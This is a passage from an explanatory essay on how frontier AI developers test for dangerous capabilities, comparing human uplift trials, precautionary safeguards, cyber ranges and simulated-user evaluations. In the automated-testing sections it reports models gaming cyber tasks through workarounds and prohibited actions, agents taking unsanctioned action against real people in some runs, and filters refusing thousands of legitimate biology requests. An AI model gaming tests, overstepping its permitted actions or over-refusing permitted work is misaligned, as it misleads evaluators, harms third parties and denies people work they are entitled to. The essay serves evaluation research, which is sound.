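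Adding another model to a trial costs much less than running a new trial, because most of the cost is the same however many models a trial covers. Righetti describes adding one as straightforward once the participants are in place. If everyone in the AI group may use any of several models, adding one more costs very little, but the result then applies to the models as a set. To get a separate result for each model, the organisers need an AI group for each, although all of these groups can share one comparison group. At Active Site's group sizes, two separate trials would need 306 people, while one trial with two AI groups would need about 230.

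### A year with six milestones

A developer that reaches six training milestones in a year could run six trials the size of Active Site's, one at each milestone, or two on fixed dates.

| | Trial at each of six milestones | Two scheduled trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $11.4 million | $3.8 million |
| Participants | 918 | 306 |
| Laboratory time | 48 weeks | 16 weeks |
| Staff time, at the first trial's rate | over 24 person-years | over 8 person-years |

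Both columns are probably too high, because they include the cost of the first trial's design work in every trial. If half of the $1.9 million went on one-time work (a share invented for illustration), six trials would cost $6.65 million and two $2.85 million. The fixed schedule would then save $3.8 million instead of $7.6 million.

The schedule also provides less information. With 306 participants across two trials, each trial has only one AI group, so four of the six models are not tested on people. Testing all six, three per trial, would take four groups per trial and 612 participants over the year. That is a third fewer than 918, compared with the two-thirds saving shown in the table. The larger saving requires relying on automated tests instead of human trials for most models.

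A large developer could pay for the trials in either column, but fitting those in the first column into a year would be much harder. One laboratory would be busy for 48 of the 52 weeks and would have to recruit for the next trial while running the current one. The developer would also have to hold back each model for at least eight weeks or release it before the trial's result was known.

The figure of six milestones is for one developer, and running a trial on every frontier model would be a much larger task. Four such models came out during Active Site's eight weeks in the laboratory, which is a rate of 26 a year. Trials of all 26 would cost $49.4 million in total and need nearly 4,000 participants. However, many releases don't need a full assessment. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a model that it has distilled or fine-tuned from one below its "High" capability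 threshold, unless there is reason to expect a significant gain in capability.

Rapid releases are a problem for the fixed schedule as well. At the same rate, about 13 frontier models would come out between the start of one trial and the next. Some might score well above any model the last trial's participants used, in which case that trial would be a poor guide to what the new scores meant. Two trials a year may already be too few. A developer could keep the schedule and add a trial whenever a new model scores far outside the range the last trial covered.

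### Two tiers of testing

OpenAI set out a similar division of work in its April 2025 framework, ten months before Righetti's proposal. It explained that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often and with less new training, so it needed tests that could keep up. This is also a reason not to define milestones only by training compute. Every model the framework covers goes through automated "Scalable Evaluations" before deployment. For each test, the company decides beforehand what score would indicate that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Slower "Deep Dives", which can include red-teaming by experts and laboratory studies by outside groups, provide more evidence on whether the automated results are right.

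OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews the scores. It may conclude that a model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards. If the scores stay below preset levels, it may conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold. It can also ask for a deep dive when it needs more evidence.

OpenAI's framework differs from Righetti's plan mainly in what prompts the slower study. In the framework, a deep dive follows a request. The introduction describes deep dives as "periodic", but the procedure sets no schedule. Waiting for a request avoids spending millions on a model that nobody is worried about. However, the request is likely to come shortly before a release, when it's too late to start a laboratory trial. And if the automated tests are wrongly reassuring, the committee may see no reason to ask for a deep dive. A scheduled trial would go ahead anyway,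 and could reveal the mistake.

Both tiers remain in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules. Like Karnofsky, OpenAI accepts in the framework that some tests can help to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but can't confirm that it has. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. In those cases, only slower evidence could justify lighter safeguards.

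Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI had begun rewriting its Preparedness Framework after the Astra findings. Much of the framework dates to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The 2025 version introduced the division between quick tests and deep dives, which the rewrite may or may not keep.

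European rules allow a fixed schedule but don't require one. Working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake wrote the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies that sign it agree to run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points throughout a model's life. They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development or several other measures. They also agree to carry out a full risk assessment, at least before putting the model on the market.

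Human trials belong with the full assessment. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists uplift studies, benchmarks and red-teaming as examples of the state-of-the-art evaluations that the code requires companies to run for each risk they identify. So the code recognises uplift studies but doesn't require one for every model, let alone at every trigger point. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), a group led by the research organisation RAND, write that such studies increasingly inform decisions about governance and deployment. This use seems to be mostly voluntary.

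Two other provisions of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* would help a developer that relied on scheduled trials. The developer need not repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, and it should take account of relevant information about similar models. It could therefore cite the last trial when it released a new model, if it could argue that the new model was similar enough to the one tested. It couldn't put off the whole assessment until the next trial, because the Code requires a full assessment before release.

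The code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Those companies can show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's enforcement powers began only on August 2, 2026.

### Who could run a shared trial

Righetti suggests that AI companies fund trials jointly, or that government AI safety institutes run them. Four developers sharing the cost of two trials a year would each pay $950,000, and they would compete less for the few people able to do the work. The EU code also encourages companies to share evaluation methods and infrastructure. Whoever runs the trials would need versions of each company's model without safeguards, and companies may be reluctant to hand these over before release. A twice-yearly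 trial could avoid some of that difficulty by testing models that are already public. The companies would also have to stay out of the grading, because they would be funding tests of their own models.

The UK's AI Security Institute is the most obvious government host. Transformer reported that it has already run studies in which beginners attempted difficult laboratory tasks with a language model. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for the institute's testing and research, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. Two trials a year at Active Site's price would cost a few per cent of that. The money alone won't provide the operations staff that Righetti considers scarce, but a permanent institute can keep a team together between trials more easily than a single project can.

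In the same month, the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money. The government's description of the lab, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, doesn't mention trials. The lab will begin by working on early detection of biological threats and on vaccines and treatments. Its broader mission includes helping the UK to "understand" biological threats, which could cover uplift studies if its leaders wanted to run them. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, mostly as computing, model credits and access to their models. Those contributions would be useful for the AI group in a trial, but they wouldn't pay for laboratory benches or supervisors. If the lab did run trials, it would also be testing models from two of its main backers.

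## The case for adding safeguards without waiting for a trial

A developer has to decide how to treat a new model before any trial of it has finished. It can add safeguards as soon as nobody can make a good argument that the model is safe, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. When it announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, Anthropic (2026) explained that it took this approach because evidence about whether a model is dangerous arrives slowly and may still be inconclusive.

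### The zone of ambiguity

Biology is Anthropic's main example of what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests for biological risk, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either.

Anthropic supported Active Site's laboratory trial but found the results ambiguous, especially because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. This delay weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. If a trial finds a large uplift, a newer model very probably gives at least as much. But a newer model may also be better at the step where participants failed, so a finding of no uplift may not apply to it. A developer that leaves its safeguards off during a trial is therefore mostly waiting for reassurance that will be out of date when it arrives.

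Suspicion can be enough to justify safeguards, even when a model probably hasn't crossed the threshold. Suppose a developer puts the chance that its model has crossed it at one in ten, and thinks a model over the threshold adds a 1% chance per year of an attack that does $100 billion in damage (these numbers are invented). The expected damage from six months without safeguards is then 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $50 million. Filters that would stop half of such attacks are worth $25 million over those six months.

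### Karnofsky's change of view

Karnofsky, who had proposed tripwires and limit evals in 2024, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He began pushing for a different policy the next month and led the work on version 3.0. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line".

The line was supposed to come early enough to stop companies from imposing significant risk, and late enough that a company reaching it could persuade the rest of the world to act. Karnofsky now thinks these points are far apart. From May 2025, Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects developers to spend a long time in this gap, which he calls the "grey zone".

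Karnofsky also came to think that attaching heavy consequences to an assessment distorts it. Under the old policy, a model that crossed either of two higher thresholds, for advanced weapons work or for dramatically faster AI research, would have required protection against state-backed thieves. He saw no plausible way to provide it in time without pausing development, possibly for years. He describes enormous pressure to declare that the company's models lacked these capabilities, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls.

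Human trials face the same pressure. Whoever runs one chooses the task and the pass mark, and interprets any uncertain result. Those choices are harder to make honestly if a positive result would halt the company. Karnofsky's account of this pressure is fairly credible because it doesn't make his employer, Anthropic, look good. His view that a unilateral pause would achieve little deserves more suspicion because it is more convenient for the company.

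### What replaced the fixed triggers

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy kept capability thresholds but changed what follows from reaching them. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8. For each threshold, it separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two can differ widely, as they do for three of the four thresholds.

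| If models can... | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 safeguards | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | Apply safeguards of at least that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on specific threats | A similar argument that covers well-resourced groups, probably with much stronger security |
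| Automate or dramatically accelerate AI research | Ambitious security research, full records of AI development, alignment tests and better internal red-teaming | An argument that covers top-tier states and malicious insiders |

In the first row, a trial with beginners would trigger few new safeguards, because Anthropic plans to keep the current ones anyway. A trial could still serve as evidence in the arguments required in the right-hand column.

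Two kinds of document have largely replaced fixed triggers. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out nonbinding public goals on which Anthropic grades itself. Risk Reports describe the dangers of its models and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify them. Anthropic still promises to delay a model in some circumstances, but these depend on competitors. For example, it would delay if it had a clear lead with a highly capable model but lacked a strong argument that the risk was contained, or if its rivals all had strong safety measures and its own fell behind theirs. According to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company clarified in April that it also remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

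The thresholds keep changing. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes since the previous report to the wording of its thresholds for AI research and new weapons. Anthropic concedes that the research threshold has been difficult to define in practice. These revisions support Karnofsky's point that good thresholds are hard to set in advance, and also his critics' worry that a company can change them later.

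The AI research threshold has since become an example of acting on expectation. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly because of automation. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company declared the threshold met in a stock-market filing on November 10. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

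Five days earlier, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had called it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, while the threshold requires a factor of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. So the zone of ambiguity extends beyond biology, even to a numerical threshold.

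### When to start building

In his METR post, Righetti distinguishes between when a company should start developing safeguards so that they are ready in time and when those safeguards have to work reliably. A single trigger treats these as one question. A rising trend on quick tests may be enough to justify starting development. Requiring the safeguards to work reliably is more burdensome and should be based on better evidence, which a trial can supply.

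Safeguards take months to build. Anthropic was already developing its ASL-3 filters, monitoring and access controls in October 2024, seven months before it activated them. If it had waited for a positive result from an eight-week trial before starting, and the work had then taken seven months, it would have had to either hold the model back or deploy it without these safeguards for about nine months.

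Much of that time is spent on work outside the research team. Karnofsky describes fitting the classifiers into production systems and making them cheap to run. Staff also had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide on exemption requests, and get other companies that serve Anthropic's models to apply the same rules. Righetti argues that deploying safeguards early lets a developer find such problems under less pressure and have tested safeguards ready when a trial shows they are needed. He also wants companies to think beforehand about which results would make safeguards necessary, so trials still have a role in his approach.

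### What precaution costs

Some of the burden of safeguards falls on scientists, because filters for dangerous biology also block some legitimate work. Dangerous requests are rare, so even an accurate filter blocks mostly harmless ones. In an illustrative case, if ten of every ten million biology requests are dangerous, a filter that catches all ten but also blocks 0.1% of the rest will refuse about 10,000 legitimate requests, or a thousand for each dangerous one.

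The usual remedies for false alarms are better filters and exemptions for trusted users, and Anthropic uses both. Righetti expects early use of safeguards to reduce false alarms, because developers can learn from stress tests and customers' complaints. These measures would help a university laboratory with an exemption more than a student without one. Karnofsky himself is unsure whether resistance to jailbreaks on these topics was worth all the effort it took.

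The case for early safeguards also depends on the filters working. A commenter on Karnofsky's post guessed that about ten hours' effort would jailbreak any model, which would hardly slow a serious attacker, but admitted to having spent perhaps five hours on the question. If that guess were right, the filters would inconvenience many scientists and add very little safety. A human trial of the model without safeguards couldn't settle this, because it wouldn't test the filters.

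Adding safeguards on suspicion also does little to persuade other companies and governments to act, as Anthropic admits. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence it could take to them, but this mostly didn't happen. A trial showing large uplift would be far more persuasive than a company's statement that it can't rule out such uplift.

However, precautions can spread without proof of danger. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies have since built comparable filters for biological weapons. Karnofsky's explanation is that governments find it much easier to require what developers already do, and that policymakers care a lot about whether a measure slows the industry down. Working filters show that the burden of filtering is manageable, but not that anyone should accept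 a more burdensome measure, such as a pause. The lack of evidence of danger remains a serious problem for the case for such measures.

The objection that has drawn the most attention is that a policy without a measurable trigger is easier to relax. Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. The commenter on Karnofsky's post recalls more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees described the policy as binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that the new version broke promises many people had relied on. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, Chris Painter, METR's director, liked the public roadmaps and risk reports but warned of a "frog-boiling" effect. He meant that a company could rationalise one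 small step after another until it accepted a danger it would once have refused.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI share some of these worries. They note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that other companies may copy the weaker promise without the new reports. But they think it is better to drop a promise openly than to leave one in place that the company wouldn't follow. The old policy had an escape clause that applied if competitors lacked similar protections, and they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. Karnofsky adds that the old policy worked mostly because staff knew a goal was public and had the leadership's support, and that the same is true of the Roadmap's goals.

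That reply works much less well if a company's leaders don't care about the goal. Outside review helps only partly. METR had seen Anthropic's private data, so it could challenge the company's reading of the AI research threshold, but Anthropic's redactions stopped METR from publishing some of the forecasts. A developer could restore some discipline by keeping safeguards on by default and stating in advance which trial result would justify removing them. Outsiders could then check the decision, and nobody would have to wait for proof of danger before acting.

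### Cheap filters and expensive delays

Adding safeguards as a precaution has worked best where they burden the developer least. Anthropic reports that it put the ASL-3 safeguards in place on its own, without an unreasonable burden on its operations. It doubts that it could do the same at higher levels, and cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

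Delaying release is a much more expensive precaution. In the earlier calculation, holding the model back for six months would prevent at most $50 million of expected damage, and a leading developer would probably lose far more than that in sales. Delaying a more capable model could prevent more harm, but attackers could still use a rival's model. That limitation is Anthropic's main reason for refusing to promise a unilateral pause.

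Short delays on suspicion are still possible. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. No incident prompted the decision, and the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead, while the delays of several years that Karnofsky feared would eliminate any existing lead.

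Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, and proposes laws to slow it instead. A legal requirement would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of waiting, because rivals would have to wait too. But evidence would again be needed, because a regulator that blocks a release on suspicion will have to defend the decision to a company that wants to go ahead.

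Precaution is hardest with open models because filters can't protect published weights, so it mostly means keeping the weights private. The doubt about Opus 4 had already lasted more than nine months when Karnofsky wrote. A developer that withheld its weights for that long would release an outdated model, if it released one at all. Much of the burden would fall on the researchers and small companies that depend on downloadable models.

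## The case for automated tests and simulated users

A developer that adds safeguards on suspicion still has to decide which models to suspect, mostly by using tests that need no human participants. Some researchers think such tests could do much of what human trials do. Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024) of SecureBio made an early version of this argument in a letter to NIST, the American standards agency. They wrote that human red-teaming is hard to scale because it often needs people to play the attackers and more people to score the results. They recommended adding question sets, tasks that a model carries out itself, and tests in which one model questions and grades another. Developers and government institutes now use more elaborate versions of all three.

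### One repair, tested three ways

Suppose a washing machine fills and spins but won't drain, and testers want to know whether a model could help someone who has never repaired anything fix it.

To make a question set, repair technicians write a few hundred multiple-choice questions with known answers. One might ask which part has probably failed if the pump hums but no water comes out. A program marks the model's answers in minutes. The score measures how much of a technician's knowledge the model has, but not whether it could find the fault in a particular machine without four possible answers to choose from.

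In a solo task, the model works on a simulated washing machine in a software environment. It can run a test cycle, read an error code, replace a part and try again, and it passes if the machine drains. This tests planning and recovery from mistakes as well as knowledge. But the task doesn't include the machine's owner, and replacing a part takes one typed command.

A simulated conversation uses three models. The first plays the owner, following instructions that describe the fault and the owner's limited knowledge. The second is the model under test, which gives advice based only on the owner's messages. The third scores the conversation against a checklist, such as whether the advice identified the blocked pump and whether it told the owner to unplug the machine first. This is the most like a human trial of the three tests, because the tested model's knowledge is useful only if the owner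 can draw it out and understand it. However, no one carries out the repair on a real washing machine, so the third model can only estimate whether the advice would have worked.

Solo tasks are most advanced in cybersecurity, where the real work also happens on computers. The simpler ones are capture-the-flag challenges, which each test a specific skill by having a model exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours.

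A model's success rate on separate skills can be much higher than its success rate on a whole range. A model with a 95% chance of completing each of a range's 32 steps, and no second attempts, would complete all of them only 19% of the time. Models can retry, which helps, but Mythos Preview still averaged only 22 of the 32 steps. It finished the range in three of ten attempts and was the first model to finish it.

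### A dozen attempts for $2,000

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, shows how fast automated tests can be. It simulates a company network with much stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gained control of the company's research systems in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Computing for all the runs cost about $2,000, and runs can be done in parallel. Active Site's laboratory trial, by comparison, took eight weeks and cost $1.9 million.

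That comparison leaves out the work of building the range, which took five months according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to beat it. The range may not stay useful for long, but while it is useful, testing each new model costs only the computing. An evaluator can also run it on the exact version that a developer plans to release, whereas Anthropic's human trials of Mythos Preview had to use an earlier version.

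Reusing the same tasks also makes models easy to compare. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests models' offensive cyber skills, ran the same 226 challenges on two successive OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 and the newer GPT-6 Astra solved 86. A model starts each run with no memory of earlier runs unless the testers provide it, whereas a human trial needs new beginners each time.

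With enough models, the results form a trend. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that frontier models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then significantly exceeded that trend. Two human trials a year would take years to produce a comparable series and would probably miss a sudden jump between trials.

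A test can be repeated exactly and still give different results. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, a later checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. That may be a real improvement, but with only ten attempts each it could easily be luck. Running fifty more attempts would help settle the question, and it is cheap because the evaluator doesn't have to recruit anyone.

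Simulated conversations are just as easy to multiply. Testers could simulate a nervous owner, a careless one and one with poor English, all with the same broken washing machine, then repeat the set for every checkpoint. They could also ask about the dangerous task itself instead of a harmless proxy, because no participant would handle anything hazardous or learn how to make it.

Automated tests still carry some danger, especially when the model can reach the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July cyber evaluation in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI found no resulting harm. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access.

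### The bounding argument

The bounding argument uses a model's test score to estimate what a person could do with it, without a human trial. If a model fails a task that is easier than the tripwire capability, it probably lacks that capability too. If it can do the whole dangerous task alone, a person's skill at using it hardly matters, because anyone who can type the request can get the result. Only models between these two bounds would need testing with people.

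The first half is the reasoning behind Karnofsky's cheap tests, and the second half would let an automated test show that a model is dangerous. *Biorisk-gym* (Dalal, Kasarla and Laino, 2026) calls these two kinds of test "rule-out" and "rule-in" evaluations. A model that doesn't know what a drain pump does can be ruled out as a repair adviser. A model that could control a robot and fix the machine itself would be ruled in, even if its owner were bad at asking questions.

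Rule-in evidence is most convincing in cybersecurity. The agents in Zero Energy received only an objective, so the person who wrote the instruction contributed almost no skill to the attack. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, but thinks a human steering the agent could improve the results. A human trial might therefore find that experts do even more with the model. Even if a comparison group did just as well without the model, the model would still have the ability it showed on its own.

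Written biology work also gives the argument some support, because Mythos Preview did about as well alone as with a trained biologist. But its protocols contained critical failures, so it didn't complete the whole task even on paper.

### When a failure is misleading

A model may fail only because testers stopped it too soon. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested up to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks, two of them in cybersecurity (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). They gave the models much larger budgets of tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, and let them submit answers repeatedly. On several benchmarks, scores kept rising well past the budgets that published evaluations typically use.

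The problem gets worse as models improve, because newer models usually make better use of a large budget. If testers keep the limit that suited last year's model, they will underestimate this year's model by more, when false reassurance is most dangerous. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, failure at that budget doesn't rule out the capability.

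A model can also get stuck on something that a person would have handled. Mythos Preview at first failed a second AISI range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts, so AISI learned little about its ability with the industrial ones. A later checkpoint completed both ranges. A model might fail the washing-machine simulation because it can't work out how to open the filter cover, which an owner would have opened without asking. The test has to be easier than the dangerous task is for a person and a model working together, and testers may find that hard to judge without watching people try.

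### When a success is misleading

Some successes come from shortcuts. AISI checked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating on cyber tasks, and found that all of them sometimes used workarounds or prohibited actions instead of the intended solution. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Real attackers don't follow rules, so some of these shortcuts may show a useful skill. But a shortcut that depends on a flaw in the test environment wouldn't work elsewhere, and a program that checks only the final answer may still count it as a success.

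The test may also be easier than the real task. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team to notice and respond to an attack, and AISI had to switch off one set of protections for technical reasons. A set-up error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI points out that an attacker would still have to get into a network and avoid or outpace its defenders. Public versions of the models also have safeguards that AISI's versions didn't.

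These are good reasons not to conclude that the models can break into any well-defended company, but weaker reasons to delay safeguards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had the same reservations and still thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own. As recently as June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which offers an open set of practice networks, had found that frontier systems could not yet reliably carry out attacks from start to finish.

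### Work that software can't do

Physical work is a more serious problem for the second half of the bounding argument. The simulated washing machine drains once the model gives the right command, but the real owner has to find a hidden screw, keep water off the floor and notice that a hose has split. A simulation contains only the difficulties its builders thought to include, and they will probably miss many that depend on tacit knowledge. A perfect score therefore shows that the model can plan the repair, but not that anyone could carry it out.

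Suppose a model produces a correct repair plan 95% of the time, and a beginner can carry out a correct plan 20% of the time (these numbers are invented). The beginner then succeeds 19% of the time. Perfect planning would raise that only to 20%. But if the model could look at a photograph and tell the beginner that a clamp was on backwards, it might double the share of correct plans the beginner could carry out, raising the overall success rate to 38%. The solo task would not measure that improvement, because its simulated parts always go on correctly.

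The same limits apply to simulated laboratory work, where a failure is more informative than a success. Esvelt and colleagues expected laboratory robots and outsourcing to take over some of the hands-on work. If that happens, a solo test will cover more of the real task, and a success will be more worrying.

### Beginners who know too much

A simulated conversation should show whether a beginner would understand the advice, but that depends on how well a model can play a beginner. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "competence paradox", in which a model playing a novice can't discard its expertise, which still shapes what it writes. The model playing the washing machine's owner was probably trained on thousands of repair guides. It can play an owner who doesn't know about the drain pump, but it may still ask the question that leads there.

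*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied this in simulated schoolchildren, which trainee and working teachers use for practice. Each simulated child had a profile of what it knew and which mistakes it should keep making. In 130 conversations where human reviewers had found at least one departure from the profile, the main problem was showing too much knowledge, which accounted for 36.5% to 66.9% of the departures across the three lessons studied. Some simulated children also recognised a misconception they were supposed to keep. A real person repairing a washing machine can't rely on noticing a mistake this way.

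The simulated beginner was more likely to show too much knowledge when it had earlier conversation to draw on. In a subtraction lesson, the researchers repeated questions that had previously caused this problem. The original model departed from its profile 61.7% of the time when it saw only the question, and between 70% and 90% of the time when it also saw some version of the earlier conversation. Because the researchers chose cases where the problem had already happened, these rates don't show how often it occurs in general. But they suggest that checking a simulated beginner with single questions isn't enough. More capable models generally kept to the profile better, but making a model reason for longer didn't reliably help.

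### An easy customer

The best comparison of simulated and real users comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, and 31 simulators played customers in the same tasks with the same AI assistant. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

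The simulators were easier to help than people. They tended to give all the relevant details at the start and stay polite when things went wrong, while people wrote short, incomplete messages and sometimes got annoyed. Only 1% of the messages from one simulator, GPT-4o, were short, compared with 29% of people's. According to *StudentSim* (2026), teachers also find simulated students too attentive, emotionally flat and too sophisticated in their language. A beginner in the eighth week of a laboratory trial may be tired, bored or ready to give up, so a simulator that never loses patience will make the model's advice look more useful than it is.

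Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) examined failed shopping tasks in *Lost in Simulation* and found that the user was mainly responsible for 62% of the failures with real people and 40% with simulated users. The share of messages containing questions was also about twice as high for simulated users. In a test of how much dangerous help a model gives, both differences would probably lead testers to overestimate what a beginner could get from it.

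Simulated users can also understate success. On the hardest tasks, which Seshadri and colleagues chose because all five simulated attempts had failed, the assistant succeeded 30.8% of the time with American users. Selection probably explains part of this gap, since some of the simulated failures may have been bad luck. Still, people sometimes find ways to complete a task that a simulator doesn't.

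Measuring uplift is harder still, because it needs a comparison group without AI help. A simulated owner limited to the internet still has everything the model learned in training. Suppose real beginners fix the washing machine 10% of the time without AI help and 40% with it, an uplift of 30 percentage points. If simulated beginners succeed 60% of the time without help and 75% with it, the simulation overstates success in both groups but shows only half the uplift, 15 points. So a developer can't assume that the simulated users' extra skill makes the results err on the side of caution.

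### Attempts to make simulated users more realistic

Some simulators track human opinion fairly well. *SimulatorArena* (2025) used 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing to compare simulated users with real ones. The best simulators used profiles of a user's background and writing style, and their ratings of AI assistants had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with people's ratings. That is useful for ranking 18 assistants, but a tripwire depends on how much a model helps, and a simulator can rank every model correctly while overstating how much all of them help.

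Other attempts to make simulated users more realistic have had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings about real customers. It made some of the simulator's behaviour more realistic, but the simulator's overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Four models trained to imitate people or play characters did no better than ordinary ones, and one sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between 24 simulators and real users in coding and writing tasks, and tried to narrow it by combining pairs of simulators with different strengths.

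The choice of simulator can also change the result. When Seshadri and colleagues kept the assistant the same and changed only the model playing the customer, the success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. If a developer's threshold lay between those figures, its model could pass or fail depending on which simulator the developer chose. The developer should at least choose its simulators in advance and report results from several.

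None of these studies involved a dangerous task or months of practical work, so their exact figures won't apply to red-team trials. The problems they describe probably will, and could be worse where the gap between experts and beginners is larger. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check the conclusions.

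### Biorisk-gym

At a hackathon in April 2026, Dalal and colleagues built a small prototype that simulated conversations about biological weapons. One model played the attacker, the model under test replied, and a third scored each reply. They ran 12 scenarios covering six stages of a biological attack, with six replies in each, and spent $15 on access to the models.

The judge marked each reply from 1 to 4 for engagement, specificity and accuracy. The "uplift score" was engagement × (specificity + accuracy) / 32. It rates replies without a comparison group, so it doesn't measure uplift as a human trial would. The average of the highest scores from each scenario was 0.716 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.458 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.047 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

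Sonnet 4.6 is much newer than Llama 3.3, and probably scored lowest because it refused. Its average of 0.047 is below 0.0625, the lowest score the formula allows, so the judge must have given some zeros. The standard error is also 0.047, which can happen only if a single scenario accounts for the whole score. Biorisk-gym therefore seems to have measured mostly the models' safeguards rather than their knowledge.

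In 14 of the 36 conversations, a later reply scored higher than the first. Dalal and colleagues take this as evidence that single questions understate the risk. That is plausible, but a later reply will often get the highest of the six scores just because the judge's marking varies. The judge was also one of the small models under test, and Dalal and colleagues warn that a weak judge may accept a plausible procedure that contains a fatal error.

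They don't claim that the prototype can show that a model is dangerous. To improve it, they suggest running a trial like the one Karnofsky described, with a human expert as the adviser, to find out what information successful beginners needed. The judge could then check whether a model supplied the same information, instead of deciding what sounds dangerous. Making this checklist would require a human trial in which enough beginners succeeded, and developers would have to guard it closely, because an attacker could also use it to learn what to ask for.

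## How to design a trial: participants, comparison group, tasks and scoring

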